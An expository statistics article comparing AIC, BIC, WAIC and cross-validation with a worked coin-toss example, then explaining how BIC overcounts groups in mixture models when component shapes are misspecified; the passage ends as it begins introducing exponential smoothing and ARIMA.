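# Comparing predictors from different model families: the limits of BIC and WAIC, and the use of held-out prediction

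## What BIC, WAIC and held-out scores measure

In statistics, model comparison means ranking probability models by how well they account for data. Often the comparison is between whole model families, sets of probability models that share a form and differ in their parameters or size, such as all mixtures of normal distributions. The usual tools are information criteria, scores that combine a model's fit to the observed data with a penalty for flexibility. Three common ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC). The main alternative is held-out prediction, which scores a model on data not used to fit it.

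The choice between these tools matters most when the predictors are of different kinds. A predictor here is anything that assigns probabilities to unseen data, including a regression, a computer program or a person relying on intuition. An information criterion derives its penalty from the model being tested, which has led to the objection that the score assumes part of what it is supposed to support. Some predictors also have no parameters to count.

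A coin-toss example shows how the scores work. Suppose 100 independent tosses give 60 heads, and we compare two models. The fair-coin model fixes the probability of heads at 0.5, so it has no parameters to estimate. The fitted-coin model has an unknown probability of heads, θ, which the analyst estimates from the tosses.

### Likelihood and the log score

The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed data, treated as a function of the model's parameters. For a particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, it is θ⁶⁰(1 − θ)⁴⁰, where θ is the probability of heads. Such numbers are tiny, so statisticians use their natural logarithm, measured in nats. The fair coin has a log-likelihood of 100 ln 0.5 = −69.31. The fitted coin's log-likelihood is highest at θ̂ = 0.6 (the hat marks the best-fitting value), where it is −67.30, or 2.01 nats higher than the fair coin's.

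The same logarithm can grade forecasts. If a predictor gave probability q to the outcome that then happened, its log score for that outcome is ln q. Suppose the true probability of heads is p and a predictor always says q. Its expected score per toss is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive below q = p, zero at q = p and negative above it, so the true probability has the highest expected score. With p = 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 scores −0.673 nats per toss on average, a forecast of 0.5 scores −0.693, and an overconfident 0.9 scores −0.984. The same holds for any set of outcomes. Forecasting Q when the truth is P lowers the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P of ln(P/Q), which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper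 Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score with this property strictly proper. They add that the scores of competing forecasters are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of cases.

Other scores are strictly proper too, but the log score is the usual choice for comparing models, partly because it is also local, which means it depends only on the probability the model gave to what happened. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) note in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* that it is the only score with both properties, apart from rescaling.

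### Why the fit to past data flatters

The fitted coin's lead of 2.01 nats is weak evidence for it. Its range of possible values includes 0.5, so its best fit is at least as good as the fair coin's whatever the tosses show. *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978), the paper that introduced BIC, starts from the same problem, that choosing by maximum likelihood always leads to the model with the most dimensions.

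Suppose the coin is fair and the 60 heads were luck. On 100 new tosses, a forecaster who says 0.6 can expect a score of −71.36, against −69.31 for one who says 0.5. The 0.6 forecast is therefore expected to score about two nats worse on the new data, although it scored two nats better on the old. This is overfitting, in which the estimate partly reflects chance variation in the sample. Gelman and colleagues point out that even if the family contains the true process, predictions of future data will be less accurate on average than the fit to past data suggests.

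The quantity of interest is therefore the score on data still to come. The expected log predictive density, or elpd, is the expected log score of the fitted model on new data from the same source, summed over as many points as the analyst observed:

elpd = Σᵢ E[ln p(ỹᵢ | y)].

Here y is the n observed data points, ỹᵢ is a new observation, p(ỹᵢ | y) is the probability (or density) the fitted model gives it, and E is the expectation over the true process. Nobody knows the true process, so elpd has to be estimated.

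### AIC

AIC corrects the in-sample fit by subtracting the number of fitted parameters, k:

AIC = −2 ln p(y | θ̂) + 2k.

Lower values are better. The factor of −2 is a historical convention, and dividing by it gives ln p(y | θ̂) − k, an estimate of the log score on new data. Subtracting k corrects for the average gap between the in-sample log-likelihood and the expected score on new data. In large samples, fitting k parameters raises the in-sample log-likelihood by about k/2 on average above what the best possible parameter values would get, and lowers the expected score on new data by about k/2 below what those values would get.

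For the fitted coin this gives −67.30 − 1 = −68.30. The fair coin has k = 0, so its score stays at −69.31. The fitted coin still scores higher under AIC, now by 1.01 nats.

The argument assumes that the estimates behave as they would in a large, well-conditioned sample. *Cross-validation FAQ* (Vehtari, 2020) lists the assumptions as a regular and true model, with predictions made from the maximum-likelihood estimate. "Regular" means roughly that different parameter values give different distributions and that the data can pin down every parameter. The count k is also wrong when a prior distribution or a hierarchical structure constrains the parameters. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a model for coaching effects in eight schools that partly pools the schools. Its effective number of parameters is between one, for the schools' common average, and eight, one for each school.

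### BIC and the probability of past data

BIC looks much like AIC, but it comes from a different question: how probable were these data under the model before anyone saw them? The answer is the marginal likelihood,

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ,

where p(θ) is the prior, the distribution over parameter values before the data. The integral averages the likelihood over every value the prior allows, good and bad. If the prior for the fitted coin is uniform between 0 and 1, the integral has an exact solution, 60! × 40!/101!, whose logarithm is −69.41. The fair coin has nothing to average over and stays at −69.31. So on this measure the fair coin is ahead, though only by a factor of about 1.1 in probability.

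Most models have no such exact solution. BIC approximates the integral by looking only at the neighbourhood of the peak. With many observations the likelihood is concentrated near θ̂, and a second-order expansion of its logarithm there gives

ln p(y | θ) ≈ ln p(y | θ̂) − (n/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀ J (θ − θ̂).

J is a k-by-k matrix that measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, per observation. There is no first-order term because the slope at a maximum is zero. The exponential of this expression has the shape of a normal distribution, whose integral is known, and the prior barely changes across so narrow a peak, so its value at the peak, p(θ̂), can stand in for the whole. The result is the Laplace approximation:

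ln p(y) ≈ ln p(y | θ̂) − (k/2) ln n + (k/2) ln 2π + ln p(θ̂) − ½ ln |J|.

The term (k/2) ln n comes from the width of the peak. In each direction the width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the share of the prior under the peak, so each parameter subtracts half of ln n from the log marginal likelihood. For the coin, J is 1/(0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.17, and the prior density is 1 everywhere. The formula gives −69.40, close to the exact value of −69.41.

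BIC keeps the first two terms and drops the other three, which do not grow with n. Multiplied by −2, this becomes

BIC = −2 ln p(y | θ̂) + k ln n.

On the log scale, the fitted coin now scores −67.30 − ½ ln 100 = −69.60. The dropped terms were worth 0.2 nats, which doesn't change the ranking here. Schwarz proved that what BIC leaves out stays bounded as the data grow, for independent observations from a well-behaved class of distributions (the exponential family) and for models that are linear subspaces of one larger model. The omitted part need not shrink to zero, so BIC can misstate a marginal likelihood by a constant factor however much data there is. BIC works for large samples because the terms it keeps eventually become much larger than those it drops. Lauritzen, in *Bayesian Asymptotics*, writes out the same discarded terms for the ratio of two models. Some variants of BIC restore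 part of them, including HBIC and IBIC, which *Information criteria exploiting latent structure for model selection in Structural Equation Models* (2026) compares with other criteria.

One of the discarded terms contains the prior, and the marginal likelihood can depend heavily on it. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, simulated 100 points from a straight line and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. With a prior variance of 0.1 on the slope and curvature coefficients, the line had the highest log marginal likelihood, −155.57 compared with −158.82 for the constant. With a variance of 10,000 on the same data, the line fell to −160.81 and the constant had the highest value. A very wide prior spreads its probability over slopes that fit very badly, which lowers the average likelihood. BIC has no prior in its formula, so its value would be the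 same in both cases. This is convenient, but it also means that BIC can't reflect a prior that someone has good reason to hold.

The marginal likelihood is also a record of predictions. By the rules of probability,

ln p(y) = Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

so it is the total log score of a forecaster who predicts each point from those before it. With a uniform prior on the coin, the forecast for heads after h heads in m tosses is (h + 1)/(m + 2): one half for the first toss, two thirds after a single head, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of all 100 outcomes gives 60! × 40!/101! again. The fitted coin loses on this count because its early forecasts, made from almost no data, are poor. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms in a marginal likelihood come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the available data. Whether those terms should count depends on the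 purpose. They belong in a test of the model together with its prior, but they say little about how the model will predict now that it has seen all the data.

So AIC and BIC can disagree even when both are working correctly, as they do with 60 heads in 100 tosses. They also select different models for real data in *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index* (2026), which analyses a time series from 1859 to 2012. On the −2 scale, the penalty per parameter is 2 for AIC and ln n for BIC, so BIC is stricter when there are eight or more observations. Gelman and colleagues say that a complicated model may predict accurately and still have a poor BIC.

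Marginal likelihoods, combined with prior probabilities for the models, give the probability that each model is the true one. This interpretation assumes that one of the candidates is true, which statisticians call the M-closed case. When none of them is true (one form of the M-open case), the models are all misspecified and this interpretation no longer holds, but a marginal likelihood can still be read as a score for a sequence of forecasts.

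### WAIC and the posterior

AIC and BIC both judge a model at its single best-fitting parameter value. A Bayesian analysis instead produces a posterior, p(θ | y), the distribution over parameter values after seeing the data, and predicts by averaging over it. WAIC scores those averaged predictions. Its first ingredient is the log pointwise predictive density, the in-sample fit:

lppd = Σᵢ ln ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

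The penalty is the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, worked out separately for each data point and then added up:

p_WAIC = Σᵢ var[ln p(yᵢ | θ)], with θ drawn from the posterior.

WAIC is −2(lppd − p_WAIC) on the AIC scale. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) defines it per data point and without the factor of 2, so published values can differ in scale.

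WAIC measures overfitting by the posterior variance of each point's log-likelihood. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) gives a series expansion that explains why. A point's in-sample score is roughly the posterior mean of its log-likelihood plus half the variance. If the model had been fitted without that point, its score would be roughly the mean minus half the variance. The two scores differ by about the variance, which WAIC subtracts from the in-sample score.

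With a uniform prior, the posterior for the coin is bell-shaped, centred near 0.598 with a standard deviation of 0.048. The posterior variance of the log-likelihood is 0.0067 for a single head and 0.0148 for a single tail. Summing these variances over the 60 heads and 40 tails gives a penalty of 0.99. The penalty almost exactly matches the coin's one parameter, although the formula doesn't count parameters. Subtracting it from the lppd of −67.30 gives −68.30, the same value as with AIC.

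In less simple models, the effective number of parameters can differ from the actual number. Gelman and colleagues describe a normal distribution whose mean must be positive. If the data put the mean near zero, about half the information comes from the constraint, and the effective number of parameters is about one half. If the data put the mean far above zero, the constraint is irrelevant and the effective number is about one. AIC would subtract one in both cases.

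WAIC also covers singular models, such as neural networks and mixtures of normal distributions, in which many parameter values can describe the same distribution. Watanabe notes that in these models BIC does not match the marginal likelihood even with unlimited data, whereas WAIC still converges to the result of leave-one-out cross-validation, described below. His proof doesn't require the family to contain the true distribution, but if a singular family doesn't contain it, the proof needs a further technical condition, which sometimes fails. The objection that WAIC takes its penalty from the model's own posterior is correct about the source, but the penalty's validity in large samples doesn't depend on the model being true.

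In small samples, the neglected terms of the series can be large if the prior is weak or a few observations strongly influence the fit. WAIC then moves back towards the in-sample score, which is too optimistic. Based on simulations, Vehtari and colleagues suggest distrusting the penalty if the variance for any single point exceeds 0.4.

### Held-out scores and cross-validation

The held-out log-likelihood directly measures how well a predictor does on new data. It is the sum of the predictor's log scores on data that nobody used to fit or choose it. Suppose another 100 tosses of the coin give 52 heads. The fair coin scores −69.31 on them, and a forecast of 0.6, fixed after the first 100 tosses, scores −70.54. A bystander who guessed 0.55 for no stated reason scores −69.42. We can't compute AIC or WAIC for the bystander's guess, because it has no parameter count k and no posterior. The held-out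 score needs only the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, so we can use it to compare all three forecasts.

Often there are no new data, and setting aside a large part of the old is wasteful. Cross-validation reuses the data by rotation. In K-fold cross-validation the analyst divides the data into K parts, fits the model to all but one of them, scores it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has had its turn. Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) is the extreme case, with one observation per part:

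elpd_LOO = Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ),

where y₋ᵢ is the data without point i. For the coin with a uniform prior, leaving out a head changes the forecast of heads to 60/101, and leaving out a tail changes the forecast of tails to 40/101. The total is 60 ln(60/101) + 40 ln(40/101) = −68.30, which agrees with WAIC to three decimal places.

Each LOO term is also a ratio of two marginal likelihoods, p(y)/p(y₋ᵢ), so LOO is built from the same kind of quantity that BIC approximates. According to Vehtari, LOO estimates predictive performance given n − 1 observations, whereas a ratio of marginal likelihoods (a Bayes factor) compares predictive performance given none.

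Refitting a model n times can be slow. For Bayesian models whose observations are independent given the parameters, the LOO probability of a point can be computed from the full-data posterior alone, as the harmonic mean of the point's likelihood over that posterior. For a head this gives 60/101, exactly the result of refitting. In practice analysts estimate the mean from a finite number of random posterior draws, and a few draws under which the point is very unlikely can dominate it. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, tested the available methods on 37 combinations of models and data sets. They conclude that the standard shortcut, Pareto smoothed importance sampling, is trustworthy only when Pareto k̂, a diagnostic of those extreme draws, is below 0.7 for every point. They also found that refitting, usually treated as the most reliable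 method, can fail too, for instance when one observation is an outlier, though their error estimate flagged those cases.

Cross-validation tends to slightly underestimate how well a model predicts, because each fit uses less than the full data. With leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO), this bias is usually negligible. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (Piironen and Vehtari, 2015) describes splitting the data into ten parts as a common compromise when n refits are too many. The analyst also has to decide what to leave out. Leaving out single measurements tests predictions for patients already in the data, while leaving out all of one patient's measurements tests predictions for a new patient, and a model may do well at one and badly at the other.

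Chance is the larger problem. In the coin example, the fitted coin's LOO score is better than the fair coin's by 1.02 nats, but the standard error of that difference (√n times the standard deviation of the point-by-point differences) is about 2. Vehtari treats any difference below 4 as small. The fair coin's better score on the further 100 tosses is therefore unsurprising.

The table gives the inputs and target of each score, with AIC, BIC and WAIC divided by −2 so that higher is better throughout.

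| Score | Input | What it estimates | Fair coin | Fitted coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised log-likelihood | Best-fitting parameters | Fit to past data only | −69.31 | −67.30 |
| AIC | Maximised likelihood, k | Log score on new data, using the best-fitting parameters | −69.31 | −68.30 |
| BIC | Maximised likelihood, k, n | Log probability of the past data under the model | −69.31 | −69.60 |
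| WAIC | Posterior, likelihood of each point | Log score on new data, averaging over the posterior | −69.31 | −68.30 |
| Cross-validation (LOO) | Predictor's probabilities, ability to refit it | Log score on new data | −69.31 | −68.30 |
| Held-out log-likelihood | Predictor's probabilities, fresh data | Log score on new data | −69.31 | −70.54 |

### Posterior predictive checks

Cross-validation is easy to confuse with the posterior predictive check, which also compares a Bayesian model's predictions with data. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted model and looks at whether the real one is unusual among them. Because the model was fitted to that same real data set, the check can be too easy to pass. Simulated sets of 100 tosses from the fitted coin average 59.8 heads, close to the observed 60. If the coin had landed heads 95 times, the simulated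 sets would have averaged about 94, and the observed count would have looked just as typical.

With a better-chosen feature, the check can reveal faults that the scores above miss. Suppose all 60 heads had come before the 40 tails. Simulated tosses would almost never contain so long a run, so a check of the longest run would show that the assumption of independence is false. AIC, BIC, WAIC and LOO would not change, because for these two models they depend only on the totals of heads and tails.

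Checking each observation against the prediction made without it combines the two methods. Leaving the observation out makes little difference for a simple model with plenty of data. For example, the fitted coin's probability for a head is 0.598 with that head included and 0.594 without it. Vehtari recommends the leave-one-out version for flexible models, small samples and data with influential observations, where including an observation can shift the prediction towards it.

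## Counting groups in data when the assumed group shape is wrong

Researchers often use BIC to decide how many groups a population contains. A psychologist may ask how many typical paths children's reading scores follow, or a biologist how many cell types a tissue sample holds. Nobody has labelled the groups in advance, so the analyst fits a mixture model, which describes the population as a weighted sum of simpler distributions called components. With two normal components the density is

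p(y) = π N(y; μ₁, σ₁²) + (1 − π) N(y; μ₂, σ₂²),

where π is the share of the population in the first component. The usual procedure, as *Class Enumeration and Parameter Recovery of Growth Mixture Modeling and Second-Order Growth* describes it, is to fit a series of models with more and more components and keep the one that fits best, often by BIC. Counting groups this way assumes that each real group has the shape of one component. If that assumption is wrong, BIC can split a single group in two.

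### One skewed population, two normal curves

Suppose the population is a single group with a long right tail, as reaction times often have. One normal curve has two parameters, a mean and a variance. Two curves have five, because the weight π also has to be estimated. The two curves fit better, since a low, wide curve on the right can cover the tail. (Analysts exclude fits in which one curve shrinks onto a single observation, where the likelihood has no upper limit.)

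Suppose extra components improve the fit by 0.05 nats per observation, which takes only moderate skew. A gamma distribution with shape parameter 6 has a skewness of 0.82 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.058 nats from the nearest normal curve, so extra components could gain up to that amount.

On the log scale, BIC subtracts 1.5 ln n for the second curve's three extra parameters. Suppose the second curve improves the fit by 0.05 nats per observation. With 100 observations the gain is 5 nats and the extra penalty is 6.9, so BIC selects one curve. It selects two from 151 observations onward, and by 1,000 the gain is 50 nats against a penalty of 10.4. Because the gain grows in proportion to n and the penalty only in proportion to ln n, any fixed gain per observation eventually exceeds the penalty. A gain of 0.01 nats per observation needs about 1,040 observations, and a gain of 0.001 needs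 about 14,400.

BIC ranks the two models correctly, because the two-curve mixture is closer to the population than a single normal curve is. But it is a mistake to conclude from this ranking that the population contains two kinds of people.

### Simulations with a single group

The best-known demonstration concerns growth mixture models. Researchers fit these models to repeated measurements of each person, and each component, called a class, has its own average path over time. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) note that researchers often want to interpret these classes as real subpopulations. Bauer and Curran (2003) challenged that interpretation in *Distributional assumptions of growth mixture models* by simulating a population with one group and showing that a model with several classes could still appear optimal when the measurements were not normal.

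Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020) extended the work in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, using the same growth model. Each simulated person had five measurements, which rose on average by 0.8 per occasion, and people varied in starting level and slope. The measurements were either normal, slightly non-normal (skewness 1, excess kurtosis 2) or more strongly non-normal (skewness 1.6, excess kurtosis 4). The researchers drew 500 samples for each distribution at each of four sample sizes. They fitted models with one and two classes to each sample, assuming in turn that the shape of a class was normal, skew normal, t (symmetric with heavy tails) or skew t (skewed with heavy tails). Only one group existed, so every choice of two classes was an error. The table gives the percentage of samples in which BIC led to that error.

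| Data | Assumed class shape | N = 50 | N = 200 | N = 800 | N = 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 35% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Skewness 1 | Normal | 68% | 9% | 15% | 86% |
| Skewness 1.6 | Normal | 32% | 15% | 41% | 100% |
| Skewness 1.6 | Skew normal | 0% | 0% | 1% | 47% |
| Skewness 1.6 | t | 0% | 1% | 17% | 99% |
| Skewness 1.6 | Skew t | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Larger samples removed the error when normal classes were fitted to normal data, but eventually made it certain when the data were skewed, as the arithmetic above predicts. The high error rates at N = 50 also occur with normal data, so they are a separate small-sample problem. A bootstrap likelihood ratio test, which compares the two fits without BIC's penalty, also chose two normal classes in every sample at N = 3,200 and skewness 1.6. A different penalty of the usual kind would therefore only have changed the sample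 size at which the error appeared.

Rindskopf, Muthén, and Cudeck and Henly each published a commentary on the 2003 article, and Bauer and Curran answered all three in a reply subtitled "Much ado about nothing?" Cudeck and Henly accepted that the error can occur, but objected that there is no true model to recover, so researchers should ask whether a mixture is useful. This is a fair defence of using a mixture as a description, but it doesn't help a researcher who then treats the classes as different kinds of patient. Guerra-Peña and colleagues point out that researchers do use normal mixtures simply to approximate an oddly shaped distribution, and that they choose the number of components with the same statistics as when they are looking for real groups. Muthén argued for checking classes against statistical tests and substantive evidence, such as whether low mathematics development predicts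 dropping out of high school.

### Three forms of circular validation

"Circular validation" has no settled meaning in statistics. A workable definition is supporting a model family with a score whose validity, candidate list or data already presuppose that family. In group counting, this could happen if the theorem behind the score assumes that the family is adequate, if the candidate list includes only members of the family, or if the analyst uses a score to choose a model and then reports the same score as evidence for it.

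The objection to the theorem is partly right. Lindholm, Zachariah and colleagues (2019), in *Data Consistency Approach to Model Validation*, say that information criteria and Bayes factors typically assume that one of the model classes contains the true process. But the Laplace approximation used for BIC needs a single well-defined peak in the likelihood, which a false model can have. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, derives the penalty of (k/2) ln n for regular models without requiring that the family contain the truth. Two normal curves fitted to a skewed population should meet the peak requirement, except that swapping the curves' names produces a second, identical peak, which only adds a constant. BIC can therefore approximate the marginal likelihood well here. However, inferring the true number of groups from the highest marginal likelihood does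 require the assumption that one of the candidates is true.

An exact Bayesian calculation also fails to count the groups when the assumed shape is wrong. Earlier work had shown that, in mixture models with a prior over every possible number of components, the posterior settles on the true number if the component shape is exactly right. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that if the shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any given finite number tends to zero as the data grow.

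The proof has two steps. First, mixtures with enough components can approximate the true distribution as closely as one likes, so with more data the posterior concentrates on mixtures ever closer to it. Second, a mixture with a fixed number of components can only get so close, so the posterior probability of any fixed number tends to zero as the data grow. The result requires some regularity conditions, which normal components with unknown means and variances satisfy. At any one sample size, the posterior may still look sharply concentrated on one number of components. Cai and colleagues show that in gene expression data from mouse brain and human lung, the favoured number rises as they include more observations.

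*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) describes misspecification of the group shape as "frequent, perhaps even invariable, in practice". *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives the example of electrical recordings from several neurons. The recordings come from a definite number of neurons, but the shape of each neuron's signal distribution is usually unclear.

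The objection that BIC can only select a model from the candidate list is strongest here. If every candidate is a mixture of normal curves, the analysis can describe skew only by adding a component. *A discussion of statistical methods to characterise early growth and its impact* describes a series of growth mixture models "starting at two" classes, compared partly by BIC, so the analysis could not have selected a single class. An upper limit on the number of components causes a similar problem. Cai and colleagues show that when the component shape is wrong and the number of components is capped, the posterior typically concentrates on the cap, so the estimated number of groups reflects a limit that someone chose for convenience.

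One response is to test whether any model on the list is acceptable. Lindholm and colleagues do this with a relative of the posterior predictive check that doesn't require the analyst to choose a feature to compare. Their statistic is

T = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − E[zᵢ])² / var[zᵢ],

where zᵢ is the log-likelihood of point i, and the mean and variance are those the model implies. They reject the family if the real data give an improbably high or low T compared with data simulated from its best-supported models. For a single normal curve, T depends on the fourth moment of the data. It averages about 1 if the population is normal and about 1.5 for the gamma population described earlier, so with enough data the test would reject the normal curve. This is useful, because BIC alone can't reject a whole list. But the rejection only shows that one normal curve is wrong, which could mean a second group or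 a single group of another shape.

The last form of circularity occurs when an analyst selects two classes because they have the lowest BIC, then reports the low BIC as confirmation that there are two groups. At N = 3,200 and skewness 1.6, two classes had the lowest BIC in all the simulated samples for which the models could be fitted, though none of them contained two groups. Two classes would also have the lowest BIC in nearly every sample that did contain two well-separated groups. Because the result is about equally likely with or without two groups, its likelihood ratio is about 1, and it is almost no evidence for them. It would be strong evidence if the analyst knew that real groups were normal, because one normal group produced it in almost none of the samples of that size. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the assumed group shape, which the BIC comparison did not test.

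### Why BIC's derivation fails for mixtures

The mathematics behind BIC fails when a mixture model has more components than the true distribution needs, which is a different problem from assuming the wrong group shape. Take the mixture α N(μ₁, 1) + (1 − α) N(μ₂, 1), with known variances and three unknown parameters, and suppose the data come from a single standard normal distribution. The mixture reproduces that distribution if both means are zero, whatever the weight α. It also does so if one component has weight 1 and mean zero, whatever the mean of the other. The best parameter values therefore form lines in the parameter space instead of a single point. The likelihood doesn't curve along these lines, so it lacks the isolated peak that the derivation needs, and the matrix J in the Laplace approximation can't be inverted. Mixtures are called singular models for this reason. *Bayesian identification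 and estimation of growth mixture models* describes the same problem in growth mixture models, where a model with K classes can become equivalent to one with fewer.

In a regular model with three parameters, the plausible share of the prior shrinks like n^(−3/2), which gives BIC's penalty of 1.5 ln n. In the singular example, the overall mean must still be within about 1/√n of zero. But the distance between the two component means only has to be below about n^(−1/4), because to a first approximation it affects only the variance of the mixture, in proportion to the square of the distance. The weight α can be almost anything. The plausible share therefore shrinks like n^(−1/2) × n^(−1/4) = n^(−3/4), and the correct penalty is 0.75 ln n. At n = 100 that is 3.5 nats, half of BIC's 6.9.

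Drton and Plummer (2013) checked this in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* by simulating samples of 50 to 100 observations. They plotted twice the log marginal likelihood of the two-component model, relative to the likelihood of the true distribution, against ln n. When the data came from two components with means of −2 and 2, the slope was −2.98, close to the −3 that BIC implies. When the data came from one standard normal distribution, the slope was −1.62, close to the −1.5 that the theory of singular models predicts.

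In general, the penalty is λ ln n plus a smaller term, where λ is the learning coefficient. It equals k/2 for regular models and is usually smaller for singular ones. For the two-component mixture, λ is 3/2 if the true distribution has two components and 3/4 if it has one. The correct penalty therefore depends on the number of components, which is what the analyst wants to find out. Plummer (2012), in *Singular Learning Theory*, calls this a "circular reasoning problem". The problem is technical, and WBIC and singular BIC each get around it.

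WBIC, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, avoids having to know λ. (Unlike the similarly named WAIC, it estimates the marginal likelihood.) The analyst raises the likelihood to the power β = 1/ln n, combines it with the prior to get a flatter posterior, and averages the log-likelihood over that posterior:

WBIC = −E_β[Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | θ)].

The method works because the log marginal likelihood equals the average of E_β[Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | θ)] over all powers β from 0 to 1. Some power must therefore give exactly that average, and Watanabe proved that this power approaches 1/ln n as the data grow. At that power, the average log-likelihood is about λ ln n below the best fit, so the method includes the penalty without calculating λ. For the 60 heads in 100 tosses with a uniform prior, −WBIC is −69.46, closer to the exact −69.41 than BIC's −69.60.

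*Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) found that WBIC generally performs adequately with informative priors but can systematically overestimate the marginal likelihood, particularly in small samples. Watanabe's proof also relies on a condition that generally fails when the true distribution lies outside the model family and the model is singular at the family's closest approximation to that distribution.

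Drton and Plummer's singular BIC deals with the circle by averaging. For the two-component model it uses two approximations to the marginal likelihood, L₂₁ for the case where the truth has one component and L₂₂ for the case where it has two. The weights should be the probabilities of those cases, which depend on the marginal likelihoods the analyst is trying to find. Drton and Plummer replace the unknown values with their approximations and solve for them, starting with the smallest model. If L₁ is the approximation for one component and the two models are equally probable beforehand, the value x for two components is the positive solution of

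x² + (L₁ − L₂₂)x − L₂₁L₁ = 0.

Suppose a second component improves the fit by 2 nats at n = 100, with the variances still known. In units of L₁, L₂₁ is e² × 100^(−1/4) = 2.34 and L₂₂ is e²/100 = 0.07, which gives x = 1.13. Singular BIC therefore favors the two-component model by 0.13 nats, while ordinary BIC favors the one-component model by 2.6 nats.

Neither repair helps when the assumed group shape is wrong. A wrong shape leads to too many components, and singular BIC can make this slightly worse because it corrects BIC's excessive penalty on extra components. With the usual smooth priors, its penalty is never heavier than BIC's, so on skewed data it would tend to add a false group at the same sample size or a smaller one. Its large-sample theory also assumes that one of the candidate models is true.

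### Held-out scores, skewed rivals and outside evidence

In the skewed example, held-out prediction also favours two normal curves over one. By AIC's rough correction of one nat per parameter, the two-curve model fitted at n = 100 should score about 5 − 3 = 2 nats better on 100 new observations, even though BIC still selects one curve. At n = 200 the expected lead is about 7 nats. Chance could hide leads this small in a single held-out set, but they grow with the data. The held-out score compares only the models already on the list, but it measures their predictions correctly, because new observations from the population will also have a long right tail.

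Adding a candidate model changes the result. Suppose the analyst also includes a single skewed curve with three parameters, and it fits as well as the two normal curves. The table gives each model's lead over one normal curve, in nats.

| Observations | Two normal curves, BIC | One skewed curve, BIC | Two normal curves, expected on new data | One skewed curve, expected on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
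| 100 | −1.9 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 200 | 2.1 | 7.4 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 39.6 | 46.5 | 47 | 49 |

The skewed curve leads at every sample size under both methods, if all the models give probabilities for the same data on the same scale. BIC separates it more clearly from the two normal curves, because having two fewer parameters gives it an advantage of ln n nats instead of 2.

But the skewed curve must have nearly the right shape. If it fits 0.01 nats per observation worse than the two normal curves, BIC will select the two curves once there are more than about 650 observations. Something similar happened in simulations by Guerra-Peña and colleagues. In their largest and most skewed samples, one skew-t class had a lower, and so better, average BIC than two (63,954 against 64,019), but the lowest average across all the shapes was 63,936, for two t classes. The researchers produced the skew by transforming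 normal data, so the skew-t shape was probably only an approximation too. The t models also converged in fewer than half of those samples, so the averages may cover different samples, and the 18-point gap is weak evidence either way.

Guerra-Peña and colleagues found the same uncertainty in real data, the reading scores of 3,856 American children measured four times in kindergarten and first grade. BIC selected four classes assuming skew t distributions, five assuming normal distributions, and six assuming either t or skew-normal distributions. The six-class skew-normal model had the lowest BIC of all. A researcher who fitted only one of these shapes could not have told from the BIC that the number of classes depended on that choice.

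The scale of measurement matters for the same reason. Guerra-Peña and colleagues give the example of a single group with a lognormal distribution. An analyst who fits normal components to it will probably select at least two. If the analyst takes logarithms first, the distribution is exactly normal and one component is enough for the same people.

Outside evidence can show how many groups there are when the shape of the distribution can't, but only if a single skewed group would not produce the same evidence. Suppose the analyst divides one skewed population into a "high" and a "low" class. The classes will differ on anything related to the measurement, such as later exam results, because one has higher scores. Finding that the classes predict an outcome therefore doesn't show that they are separate groups. A better test is whether class membership still predicts the outcome among people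 with the same scores, or whether a separate measurement, such as a genetic marker, divides the population at the same place.

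## Exponential smoothing against ARIMA in forecasting

An analyst can use BIC to compare one skewed curve with two normal curves because both give probabilities for the same data on the same scale. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA models often don't meet this condition, even when they are fitted to the same series.

Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past values, in which older values count for less. In its simplest form the forecast is a level, ℓ, that moves part of the way towards each new observation y:

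ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁.

With α = 0.3, simple exponential smoothing moves the level 30% of the way from its previous value to the new observation. Other versions add a trend or a seasonal pattern. The models behind these methods are called ETS, for error, trend and seasonality, with a letter for each part. ETS(A,N,N) has additive errors, no trend and no seasonality. An M in first place means the errors grow in proportion to the level of the series.

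ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. If a series does not stay around a constant level, the analyst first takes differences, replacing each value with its change from the previous value or from the same season a year earlier. The model then predicts the next value of the differenced series from its recent values and recent forecast errors. In ARIMA(p,d,q), p is the number of past values the model uses, d is the number of times the analyst takes differences, and q is the number of past errors the model uses.

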